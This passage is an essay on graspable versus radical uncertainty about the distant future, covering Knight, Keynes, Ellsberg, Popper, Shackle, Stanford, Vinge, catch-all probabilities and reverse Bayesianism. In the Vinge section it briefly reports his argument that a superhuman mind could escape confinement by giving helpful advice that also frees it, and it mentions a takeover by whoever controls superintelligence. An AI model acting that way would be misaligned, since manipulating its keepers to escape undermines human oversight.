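# Can We Reason About an Unknown Future? Graspable and Radical Uncertainty, and the Ethics of Catastrophe

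## What is being asked, and what kinds of uncertainty are there?

Over the past century, economists and philosophers have distinguished several kinds of uncertainty about the future. Sometimes a person knows what could happen and how likely each outcome is. Sometimes the person can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities, and sometimes the list is incomplete. All of these can be called "graspable uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that our concepts, evidence and methods of inference can constrain. Radical uncertainty, in the strict sense, means that nothing in our concepts or evidence constrains what may happen.

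The dilemma is whether our uncertainty about the distant future is graspable or radical, and either answer raises a difficulty. If it is graspable, we have to judge worry about a future catastrophe against estimates of how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be and what could prevent it. We may then find that we worry too much or too little, and the worry competes with others for the same money and effort. If the uncertainty is radical, we may have nothing definite to worry about. When we call a future state of the world a catastrophe, we already claim to know something about it, at least that it would be bad by a standard that applies to it.

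Both attitudes appear in print. The astronomer Martin Rees, as the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy reports, put the odds that humankind will survive the twenty-first century at no better than even. That estimate makes sense only if the future is graspable. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that the unknowns that matter most are unknowable, and that this leaves ample room for both dread and hope. This should trouble anyone who argues that we should be afraid because we have no idea what will succeed us, since having no idea supports hope equally well. To justify fear but not hope, they need to know something about what they fear.

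### Risk: an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls

An urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and someone draws one without looking. Red and black each have a probability of one half. This is an example of risk, because we know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Nobody can predict the single draw, but we can estimate the results of many draws. Someone who draws a thousand times, putting the ball back each time, should expect about 500 reds, with a roughly 95 per cent chance of getting between 469 and 531.

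The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, gave the word this restricted meaning. He wanted to explain why businesses earn profits, and he thought the answer depended on which losses a business can predict in total. In one of his examples, a champagne producer cannot tell which bottle will burst next, but nearly the same share bursts every year, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or glass. Insurance turns losses from house fires into a fixed cost by pooling many owners. Knight distinguished two ways of finding such probabilities. We can calculate them in advance for a perfect die from its shape, but for fires we have to count past cases.

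Pooling risks helps little when a loss would end the series. Knight thought that a sensible person hardly ever treats a gamble as an isolated case, except when it stakes their whole fortune or life. A gamble with a species' survival falls under that exception. There are no other humanities to spread the loss across, and no record of their fates from which to calculate a frequency. If we are to have a probability of extinction, it must come from another kind of evidence.

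### Knightian uncertainty: an urn in an unknown ratio

Now suppose the urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and we don't know how many there are of each. This is a case of Knightian uncertainty, because we can name the two possible outcomes but have no well-founded probability for either.

Knight traced this uncertainty to the uniqueness of each case. A manufacturer thinking of enlarging a factory cannot look up how often such extensions succeed, because no other case is similar enough to compare. The manufacturer forms an estimate anyway, then judges how far to trust it. Knight insisted that these are separate judgments, since what people do depends as much on their confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself.

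The British economist John Maynard Keynes approached the same distinction from logic in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He took probability to be a relation between evidence and a hypothesis that determines how strongly it is rational to believe the hypothesis, given what we know. He denied that we can always express this relation as a number. He also described the "weight" of an argument, which increases with any new relevant evidence, even evidence that lowers the probability. He compared two urns much like the ones above and gave the chance of drawing a given colour as one half in both cases, but with greater weight where we know the proportions.

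Sixteen years later Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied the idea to history. His examples of uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and the weather is only moderately so. For his four examples, there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability. "We simply do not know," he wrote, but we still have to act, and we usually do so by assuming that things will go on much as they are or by copying what everyone else does.

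Knight thought that not knowing the probability makes no difference to what a person should choose in a bet, because someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls has to act as if the chances were equal. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) found that many people refuse to act that way. He asked them to imagine winning $100 for drawing a ball of a named colour, and to choose between an urn with 50 balls of each colour and an urn with an unknown ratio. Most had no preference between red and black within either urn, but most preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio, whichever colour they were betting on.

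No assignment of probabilities fits that pattern. Let *p* be the probability that such a person gives to drawing red from the uncounted urn. If they prefer the counted urn when betting on red, *p* must be less than ½. If they also prefer it when betting on black, 1 − *p* must be less than ½, so *p* must be greater than ½, which contradicts the first result. Showing people a sample of one red and one black ball from the uncounted urn made them only a little less reluctant to draw from it.

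Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, from hypothetical bets, so they are weak evidence of how common the preference is. They are still important because the people who held on to the preference included the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice imply that a reasonable person's bets always reveal probabilities. Ellsberg concluded that people consider something besides how good an outcome is and how likely it seems. He called this ambiguity, and said it depends on the amount, type and reliability of their information and on how far the sources agree.

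We can still infer a good deal about an urn whose mix of red and black balls is unknown. Any ball drawn will be red or black, so a bet on "red or black" is safe. Drawing one ball of each color proves that the urn is neither all red nor all black. In another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. The probability of drawing red is exactly one third, while the probability of drawing black may be anywhere from zero to two thirds. We can calculate with that whole range, an approach called imprecise probabilities. Followers of Savage would instead calculate with a single number from the range, chosen by personal judgment. Dupuy complains that this leaves no difference between uncertainty and risk.

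### Unawareness: an urn with colours nobody has thought of

Suppose we have been drawing balls from an urn for some time, have seen only red and black, and have divided our expectations between those two colours. Then we draw a green ball. We had never assigned green a probability, even a low one, because we had not thought of it. Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possible outcomes, and a better estimate of the ratio of red to black would not have removed it.

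Knight mentioned such cases only briefly. After listing five ways in which people differ in dealing with uncertainty, he added, as a possible further factor, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that we can hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment. These cases are peculiarly difficult because a person may have no sign that anything is missing. Textbook logics of knowledge often assume that people who don't know something know that they don't know it. Dupuy rejects this assumption for new technological and environmental threats, and compares our position to the blind spot of the eye, where we don't notice that we are failing to see.

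People can still suspect that their list is incomplete. Someone who has been surprised once may add a catch-all entry for "some other colour" and put some probability on it. This entry gives no guidance about green in particular, and the urn gives no basis for deciding how much probability the entry should receive. But the entry does have content, because whatever comes out will be a ball of some colour, small enough to pass through the neck of the urn. We can settle a bet on "neither red nor black" as easily as a bet on red. A cautious person can also prepare for surprises without knowing which ones to expect, for instance by not staking everything on the two familiar colours.

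### Radical uncertainty: a container to which none of our concepts is known to apply

In the last case, there is a container, and we do not know whether it holds separate things, whether those things have colours, whether taking one out would leave the others as they were, or whether "taking out" means anything for them. This is radical uncertainty. Adding "something else" to a list of outcomes no longer helps, because the meaning of a catch-all depends on the heading of the list. In a list of colours it means "some other colour", which is a definite class of outcomes, but "something other than anything we can conceive" is not a class we could recognise if we met it.

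Very little inference is possible here. We cannot distribute probability over the outcomes because we have no way of dividing them up, and even a range from zero to one must be the probability of some proposition. Two people could not settle a bet because they would not know what counted as winning. They also could not rank the outcomes because they would know no features to compare. The illustration is slightly misleading because it describes a container with contents, and those are our concepts too.

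Knight argued that ordinary inference works by analogy from the present to the absent. This requires things to behave in the same way under the same circumstances and to share a manageable number of properties. If the members of a class have no real property in common, we cannot validly reason from one to another. If the world changed so thoroughly that nothing kept its identity, we could not reason at all. Knight mentioned this possibility but set it aside because he thought the universe was knowable so far beyond our powers of dealing with it that we could ignore any limit that came from the universe itself.

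The uncertainty in Knight's book is much milder than the phrase "radical uncertainty" now suggests. His manufacturer knows what a factory is, what would count as success, and roughly which things could go wrong. Knight doubted that anyone ever makes a judgment with no basis of comparison. He also observed that even true uncertainties show some regularity when we group them by almost any similarity. Economists who call this condition radical uncertainty are using the phrase loosely, and an argument that starts from the weaker notion needs further support to reach conclusions that depend on the stronger one.

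It is easy to slide from one to the other. Katzenstein, writing about global warming and artificial intelligence, describes a "vast terrain of unimagined and unimaginable events" beyond the rare event that we know of but cannot predict. An unimagined event is like the green ball, which anyone could have imagined and nobody did, whereas an unimaginable event would belong in the container. History offers plenty of evidence for unimagined events, and each one that historians have described is evidence that our concepts could cope with it, though sometimes only after a struggle to extend them.

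### Ignorance and indeterminacy, the unknown and the unknowable

People often confuse two other distinctions with the one between graspable and radical uncertainty. The first is between ignorance, where we lack knowledge of the world, and indeterminacy, where the world itself is unsettled. Dupuy points out that *Unbestimmtheit*, the German word in Heisenberg's principle of quantum physics, covers both meanings, while English speakers must choose between "uncertainty" and "indeterminacy".

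Knight faced the same choice with his urns. If natural laws fix everything, which ball the hand will pick is already settled, and the probability of one half describes only our ignorance. He found that unsatisfying. He thought that when we toss a coin, we know there is no reason to expect heads, rather than merely lacking one. He took the success of probability calculations as support for real indeterminacy in the world. A determinist can reply that small causes too complicated to trace would produce the same results, and Knight conceded that he could not prove otherwise.

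It matters little for the dilemma who is right. If the draw from the counted urn is truly indeterminate, so that not even a perfect observer could say which colour will come, the probability of red is still exactly one half, and the case is still one of risk. If every future event is already fixed down to the last detail, some of those events might still be of a kind that our concepts do not fit. Whether the future is determined therefore does not settle whether it is graspable or radically uncertain, and "we can say nothing about it" does not follow from "the future is not yet determined" without a further premise.

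The other distinction is between what we do not know now and what we could never know. The ratio in the uncounted urn is merely unknown, since somebody can tip the balls out and count them. Dupuy contrasts this with the fall of a die, which physicists regard as deterministic but so sensitive to its starting conditions that only an infinite calculator could predict it. He argues that our finiteness is a permanent part of the human condition, and concludes that we should treat such uncertainty as objective, although it would vanish for an infinite observer.

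Yet the die is also the textbook example of risk. We can never know which face will turn up, but we know that the chance of a six is one in six, so we can reason about something even if it is unknowable in principle. It may also be possible for something to be knowable in principle but beyond our reasoning for now. A small child who has no concept of debt cannot hold even a mistaken opinion about whether a bank is solvent, but will acquire the concept within a few years. Radical uncertainty might pass in a similar way if we could acquire the concepts we lack.

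The distinction affects whether it makes sense to delay action. It can be sensible to pay for research before acting if the research could remove the unknown and the danger leaves enough time. Waiting for an answer that no research could provide would delay action forever.

### The two horns

With these terms in place, the dilemma comes down to two claims about what concern for the future can rest on.

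1. If our uncertainty about the distant future is graspable, then ethical concern about a possible catastrophe can rest on judgments of its likelihood, its badness and the means of preventing it. These may be rough, and may take the form of ranges instead of single numbers, but the concern has to grow or shrink with them.
2. If our uncertainty about the distant future is radical, then ethical concern cannot rest on any such judgment. A post-human intelligence, meaning a descendant or product of human technology that no longer belongs to the human world, becomes a radical alien: we do not know that any of our concepts of mind, aim or value applies to it. We can say neither that it would be better than us nor that it would be worse.

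The dilemma is a reconstruction, and no single text seems to state it in this form. The philosophers David Roden and Reza Negarestani, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, and Dupuy come closest. Each supplies or disputes part of the argument, and attributing both claims to any one of them would be a mistake.

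## Why might the future lie beyond our knowledge?

The claim that our uncertainty about the distant future is radical needs more support than the fact that forecasts often fail, since forecasters can be wrong even about things we can easily conceive of. Four writers have given general reasons to think that we cannot predict the future. The philosopher Karl Popper appealed to the growth of knowledge, the economist George Shackle to human choice, the philosopher Kyle Stanford to the history of science, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge to the prospect of minds greater than ours. An argument of this kind would establish radical uncertainty only if it showed that we can know nothing at all about what is coming. It might instead show only that we cannot predict details or that our list of possibilities is incomplete.

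### Popper: we cannot know today what we will discover tomorrow

Popper was attacking a view he called historicism, which holds that history follows laws and that a social science could use them to predict its course. Marxism was his chief example. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he condensed his case into five steps, which Richard McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, examines one by one. The first three are the core of the argument:

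1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the course of history.

Popper went on to conclude that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore collapses.

The first premise is hard to deny. Antibiotics changed history, and nobody could have allowed for them before their discovery. The second premise rests on the idea that anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. He said he had formally proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

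McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day and could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. Marx's case is odder because, McDonough argues, he gave capitalists the knowledge they needed to prevent the fall of capitalism by publishing his account of how it would happen.

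One critic, writing in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, thinks the second premise is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things that people will know later and that nobody knows now. Nobody can have such knowledge now, but it does not follow that there will be any. Similarly, students can't know the answers they don't know, but this doesn't show that they will get any exam questions wrong. The critic still bets that unforeseen discoveries will shape history, because they always have. That is sensible, but it infers the future from the past, so anyone who relies on it already assumes that we can learn something about the future from evidence.

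People can also foresee a discovery in outline without being able to make it. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television, though they did not know how to build a set. Popper's second premise rules out only knowing the content of a discovery in advance. We can still predict that somebody will find a way to do a certain thing, or that nobody will find a way to do something physically impossible.

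Popper limited his conclusion. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface, where he wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He also separated conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought science mostly makes the conditional kind. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and human society is none of these things.

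Conditional predictions are enough for many purposes. Astronomers who find a large asteroid on a collision course can predict that it will hit the Earth on a certain date unless something diverts it. Popper's argument rules out only predicting whether people will have learned how to divert it by then.

Physical limits constrain the future whatever anyone discovers. If nothing can travel faster than light, nothing that leaves the Earth today can be more than 1,000 light-years away in 1,000 years, a small distance in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across. Energy is limited too. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. If our use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years, so growth would have to slow by then or draw on something other than the Sun. Popper warned against confusing trends with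 laws, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, and in this case we can infer from a law that a trend cannot go on forever.

Base rates, meaning how often events of a certain kind have happened in the past, provide a third constraint. An asteroid about ten kilometres wide strikes the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of a strike in any given century is about one in a million. New knowledge might help people to prevent such an impact, but it would not change how often these asteroids come our way. Popper's argument therefore shows that we cannot predict the details of a history that depends on discoveries, but it comes nowhere near showing that we know nothing about the future. It also gives us good reason to suspect that we have overlooked some outcomes.

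### Shackle: choices create new possibilities

In Popper's argument the missing discoveries may already be there to find, much as the green ball lay in the urn before anyone drew it. Shackle, an English economist who wrote from the 1930s to the 1980s, thought that the urn itself changes, because people keep putting new balls into it. He objected to economists who treated a decision as a selection from a ready-made list of outcomes. His argument, which runs through several books, goes roughly like this:

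1. When people choose, they choose among outcomes that they imagine.
2. Imagination can produce something truly new, which earlier circumstances did not fix.
3. Each choice alters the situation in which other people will imagine and choose.
4. Therefore, nobody can draw up in advance a complete list of what may happen.

Before anyone had written a detective novel, for example, a publisher could not have listed a boom in detective novels among the possible states of the book market. More sales data would not have helped, because that kind of book did not exist until a writer thought of it. Once the books existed, other people could choose to film them or parody them.

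Shackle concluded that probability is the wrong tool for decisions of this kind. The probabilities of a complete list of outcomes must add up to one, so any probability given to a newly imagined outcome has to come from the others. He proposed instead measuring "potential surprise", which is how surprised a person would be if an outcome happened. Potential surprise has no fixed total, so someone who considers five rival outcomes perfectly possible can think of a sixth without changing their assessment of the first five.

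A determinist will reject the second premise and say that earlier causes fixed what the novelist would imagine. As with the draw from the urn, this makes less difference than it seems to. Even if the novel was bound to appear, the publisher could have listed it only by thinking of it first. Shackle's conclusion about lists still holds for Popper's reasons, without any claim that the future is indeterminate, and the argument then establishes unawareness.

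New choices open up new possibilities, but they do not make everything possible. An engineer can imagine a kind of bridge that nobody has thought of, but the bridge will still have to carry its own weight. A longer series of choices takes us further from any list of possibilities we could write today, but the same limits apply to each choice.

Shackle agreed, arguing in *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961) that decisions make sense only when uncertainty has bounds. If people knew everything that was going to happen, they would have nothing left to decide, and if nature had no order, they could not connect any act with a result, so their decisions would have no power. Radical uncertainty about everything would make choice pointless in this second way, so Shackle's theory of choice depends on its absence. Someone could still hold that uncertainty about the very distant future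 has no bounds, but they would need a different argument.

### Stanford: scientists have missed the theories that replaced theirs

The replies to Popper and Shackle both rely on present-day science to say what the limits are. The American philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a reason to doubt how much of that science will last. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he described what he called the problem of unconceived alternatives:

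1. Throughout history, scientists have failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their time at least as well as the theories they accepted, and that later scientists went on to adopt.
2. Today's scientists are probably in the same position.
3. Therefore, we have reason to doubt what our best theories tell us about parts of nature that are hard to investigate.

For example, the evidence available to astronomers in the eighteenth century fitted Einstein's general relativity as well as it fitted Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers did not consider Einstein's theory because nobody had imagined that gravity might be a curvature of space and time. Many of Stanford's own examples come from nineteenth-century biology, where Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity without considering kinds of explanation that biologists later took up.

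Anjan Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, compares Stanford's argument with an older one, the pessimistic induction, which holds that our theories are probably false because most past theories were. Stanford moved the emphasis from the theories to the people who think of them. Because his argument concerns what people can conceive of, it is closer to radical uncertainty than Popper's. If scientists regularly fail to conceive of the truth about heredity or gravity, we might expect them to fail with the distant future as well.

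However, the historical record cannot show that some theories are unimaginable, which is the strongest version of that worry, because people eventually thought of every missed theory in it. Stanford did not claim that it could. According to Chakravartty, his concern was theories that compete on the evidence available at a given time, and he dismissed as radical scepticism the idea that rivals might remain tied on all possible evidence.

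Chakravartty accepts that scientists miss alternatives, and thinks this should surprise nobody who has been paying attention. But he denies that this makes all our knowledge of unobservable things doubtful, since parts of a theory can survive when the whole does not. J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but all believed it had negative charge. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a wave in an invisible substance, the aether. Physicists later gave up the aether, but Fresnel's work is the standard example for philosophers who think mathematical structure tends to survive a change of theory.

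Stanford had two answers to this kind of reply. One was that so much of each theory has to go that saving the rest achieves little. The other was that we recognise the lasting parts only afterwards, which doesn't help us decide what to believe today. Chakravartty offers a test that we can apply in advance. He says we should trust a claim when we have causal knowledge detailed enough to systematically manipulate the thing it describes. Physicists could do that with negative charge. He admits that he only sketches the position, but the test is sensible, and it would separate well-tested properties from speculation about what lies behind them.

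Other philosophers doubt that the problem affects all theories equally. Magnus (2009) defends Stanford's argument against Chakravartty's complaint that it is a red herring, because the argument explains why science falls short when it does. But he thinks it supports doubt about only some theories. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the chance of an overlooked rival depends on how scientific communities are organised and how long ago the theory appeared. If that is right, a theory that many competing researchers have tried to replace for a century is safer than one that a small group adopted last year. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* adds that the cases are hard to count, because nobody has defined precisely which unconceived alternatives are relevant.

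A new theory has to account for the evidence that supported the old one, and this is what matters most for predictions about the future. When physicists replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's, the predicted dates of eclipses did not change. We can expect the physics of the year 3000 to agree closely with ours about everything we have tested thoroughly, but it may differ about conditions nobody has tested. This doubt affects some constraints on the future more than others. The rate of asteroid impacts rests largely on counts of craters and of objects in the sky, which a new fundamental theory would hardly affect. The limit of 1,000 light-years is less secure because it covers every possible means of travel, including any that might work in conditions no laboratory has produced. Stanford's argument gives us reason to hold such a limit less firmly and to accept that our list of possible technologies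 may have large gaps. This is still a case of unawareness, extended to the laws of nature.

### Vinge: minds greater than ours

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives reason to doubt that people will go on understanding the world as it changes. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge forecast that technology would produce intelligence greater than human within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. These minds would then create still more intelligent ones, each time more quickly.

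Vinge compared the change with the rise of humankind. Most animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such tests much faster still would surpass us in the same way. He called this event the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had noticed it first, as an opaque wall across the future. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now it got in the way of stories about travel between planets.

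Other people used the word "singularity" for quite different ideas. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| School | Strong claim | What it implies about prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology advances along smooth curves, usually exponential ones | We can say fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
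| Event horizon | Only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman one could know what it would do | The future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Each improvement in intelligence sets off more than one further improvement of similar size | Intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another and that the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's curves of computing power to predict the year 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, cannot also say that nothing after its arrival is predictable. He named Vinge as the advocate of the event-horizon school. Its strong claim depends on this argument:

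1. Technology will produce minds more intelligent than any human, and these minds will shape events.
2. To know what a mind will do, one has to be at least as intelligent as it is.
3. Therefore, nobody now alive can predict anything about the future after such minds appear.

This conclusion, unlike Popper's, Shackle's or Stanford's, is as strong as radical uncertainty requires, but the second premise does not support it. Yudkowsky illustrates the premise with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He argues that to know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. That may be true of its exact moves, but a beginner knows that every move will be legal and can expect the computer to win. Later writers call this combination Vingean uncertainty. We can learn a good deal from the rules and aim of the game even when we cannot follow the play.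 If superhuman minds live in a physical world, they face rules too, including whichever of our physical laws are correct.

Vinge made several claims about the future beyond the Singularity. He argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined, because one that thought a million times faster than its keepers would come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. He warned that human extinction was possible. He expected minds to exchange information far faster than people can talk, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. The immortality he imagined would last no longer than the universe could. And since "we are the initiators", he thought people could set the starting conditions so that things turned out less badly, though it might be unclear which actions would help. These claims could all be wrong, but Vinge would have had no reason to make them if nobody could say anything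 about the period after the Singularity.

Forethought's more recent *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges to prepare for, including a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, the rights of digital beings, and destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. The last is a catch-all, so the paper treats the future as a case of unawareness.

Vinge also provides a better argument for the event horizon. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a different order. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. If strongly superhuman minds stand to us as we stand to dogs, their ideas and aims might be beyond the reach of any amount of human thought. The scientists Stanford discusses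 were not in this position, because the people who came up with the missing theories had brains much like theirs.

This is the closest any of the four writers comes to radical uncertainty, but the argument depends on a premise that the analogy only suggests, that some ideas lie permanently beyond human understanding. Unlike dogs, people can write, calculate and extend their concepts when these fail them, which might matter here. The physicist David Deutsch denies that anything is permanently beyond the understanding of beings who can do this. The analogy also allows the dog some knowledge. It will never understand why its owner goes to an office, but it can learn when she comes home. Physical limits also still apply to the owner, who cannot be in two places at once however clever she is.

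Vinge thought the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because he took that frame to assume separate, unchanging minds that exchange little information. But in the same passage he expected that some ethical notions would still apply, and that much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

### Could the four arguments work together?

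If all four arguments succeed as far as they can, the distant future will contain discoveries we cannot state, options nobody has imagined, physical theories that differ from ours, and minds whose reasoning we cannot follow. Any list of possibilities we made today would leave out most of what mattered. This may be what people mean when they say we know nothing about the future.

Each argument still depends on some knowledge of the future. Popper assumed that discoveries would keep affecting history, Stanford that science would go on as it had before, and Vinge that intelligence would keep giving power to those who have it. A case for radical uncertainty can rely on such knowledge without refuting itself. From what we know about the near future, we could in principle learn that none of our knowledge applies after a certain point, just as a sailor can have good evidence that a chart ends at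 a certain line without knowing anything about the waters beyond it.

These arguments do not show that all our models would fail at once. When Vinge wrote that we would have to discard our models, this applied most obviously to models of economies and governments, which assume that people make the decisions. A model of how much energy the Sun gives off does not depend on who makes decisions. Popper's argument establishes that details are unpredictable, and together with Shackle's and Stanford's it makes a strong case for unawareness. The slogan of the event-horizon school states radical uncertainty without establishing it. Vinge's idea of strong superhumanity might lead to radical uncertainty about what post-human minds think and want, while leaving us able to reason about the matter and energy they would have to work with. Even that narrower conclusion requires a reason to believe that such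 minds could lie permanently outside our concepts, and the philosopher David Roden has tried to supply one.

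## How can anyone reason about possibilities nobody has thought of?

If our list of future possibilities probably has gaps, a method that needs a complete list is of little use for the distant future. Philosophers and economists have tried to extend probability theory to lists that have gaps and can grow. Writers on artificial intelligence have tried to predict results from what an agent wants and how capable it is, without listing what it might do.

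### Why a new possibility breaks the usual rules

Bayesians hold that a reasonable person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. One of their arguments is about betting. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will win, so this person pays £1.20 to get £1 back. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. To avoid a Dutch book, a person must assign probabilities that add up to 1 across a full list of rival possibilities.

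Bayesians also have a rule for learning from evidence, called conditionalisation. A fair die has a one in six chance of showing a six. If we learn that it has landed on an even number, we rule out one, three and five and divide the probability equally among two, four and six, so the chance of a six rises to one in three. In symbols, after learning *E*, our new probability for *A* should be *P*(*A* and *E*) / *P*(*E*).

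Conditionalisation lets people rule out possibilities but not add new ones. Suppose someone thinks a ball drawn from an urn has a one-half probability of being red and a one-half probability of being black. They then give "red or black" a probability of one, and conditionalising on evidence can never lower it, because every possibility that remains is still red or black. If a green ball is drawn, the rule gives them no way to start believing in green.

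### The catch-all

One remedy is to include "something else" in the list of possibilities from the beginning. The American philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony did this in his 1970 essay "Scientific Inference". The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count him among several writers who have used such a catch-all to deal with new scientific theories. A discovery then divides the catch-all instead of adding a new entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a new disease, which doctors take out of the catch-all and list as a possible cause of their patients' symptoms.

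Suppose a doctor gives influenza a probability of 0.6, a cold 0.3 and "some other illness" 0.1. When she reads about a newly discovered virus, she might move 0.07 from "some other illness" to the virus and leave 0.03 for illnesses still unknown. The total is still one, so she has broken no rule of probability. But this works only if she gave "some other illness" a high enough probability to begin with. If the new virus should have a probability of 0.5, she can't take all of it from 0.1.

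In some fields, people can estimate how large the catch-all should be. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies in a forest, including 30 that are the only specimens of their species in the collection. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet in the collection is about 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent, according to a rule that the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing. The naturalist can therefore estimate the probability of a surprise without knowing what it will be. But the rule assumes that she goes on sampling the same forest in the same way, and she cannot use it to predict whether the new butterfly will be blue or whether its caterpillars will eat the crops.

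A catch-all also causes trouble when new evidence comes in. To learn from a symptom, the doctor has to know how likely each illness is to produce it, and she cannot know this for an illness nobody has described. Suppose she gives influenza a probability of 0.9 and the catch-all 0.1, and the patient develops a rash, which one influenza patient in a hundred gets. The catch-all stays at 0.1 if unknown illnesses cause rashes equally rarely, but rises to about 0.85 if they cause rashes half the time. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, respond by describing the catch-all with sets of probability assignments instead of a single one. This reflects what the doctor knows more accurately, but if her set includes both of these rash rates, her probability for the catch-all after the rash ranges from 0.1 to 0.85.

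Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic objection. If the catch-all means "every other way the world might be", a person can make sense of it only by first grasping the set of all possibilities and then removing the ones already listed. But nobody who hasn't thought of some of the possibilities can grasp the whole set, and the idea of such a set may not even be coherent. They therefore prefer a more modest entry, a "subjective catch-all", which stands for a broad class of events that a person suspects they have left out and might be able to fill in later.

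People use catch-all entries like this all the time. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without specifying whether it will be a collision or an attack by magpies. Steele and Stefánsson point out that such descriptions vary in how abstract they are, with no sharp line between ordinary ones and a catch-all. This supports using a catch-all for unawareness, but not for radical uncertainty, where we have no class of events to describe.

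### Reverse Bayesianism

People who don't realize that their list of possibilities is incomplete have no catch-all to divide, so they need a rule for revising their probabilities after a surprise. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed making room for the new possibility while keeping the old probabilities in the same ratios to one another.

Suppose we think exactly one of three things will happen, and we give *A* a probability of 0.5, *B* 0.3 and *C* 0.2. We then discover a fourth possibility, *D*, and give it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the other three, so we multiply each of their old probabilities by 0.8.

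| Possibility | Before the discovery | After the discovery | If we then learn that *D* is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| *B* | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| *C* | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| *D* | not on the list | 0.20 | 0 |

*A* is still five thirds as likely as *B*, as it was before the discovery. The rule's name suits it because making room for *D* is conditionalisation in reverse. As the last column shows, if we cross out *D* and conditionalise, we get back exactly the probabilities we started with.

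The rule does not determine how much probability *D* should get. If we had given it 0.6, we would have multiplied the others by 0.4, and their ratios would have been the same. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose, including that a person's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which other acts are under consideration. The idea behind this is that people should not change their minds more than a discovery requires. If learning about *D* gives us no evidence about whether *A* is likelier than *B*, we have no reason to revise that comparison.

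### When a discovery changes the old comparisons

Steele and Stefánsson agree that the rule often gives the right result. Someone who rents a flat may think that new neighbours are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet. If it then occurs to her for the first time that the landlord might sell the flat, she has no reason to change that estimate.

Other discoveries do give a reason to change the relative probabilities of the existing possibilities. In one of their examples, a man whose partner has told him she is working late sees her enter his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being close friends. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not crossed his mind. If he had thought an affair eight times as likely as friendship, then under reverse Bayesianism he should keep that ratio.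 But a party would explain why the two would meet secretly even if they were only friends, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship.

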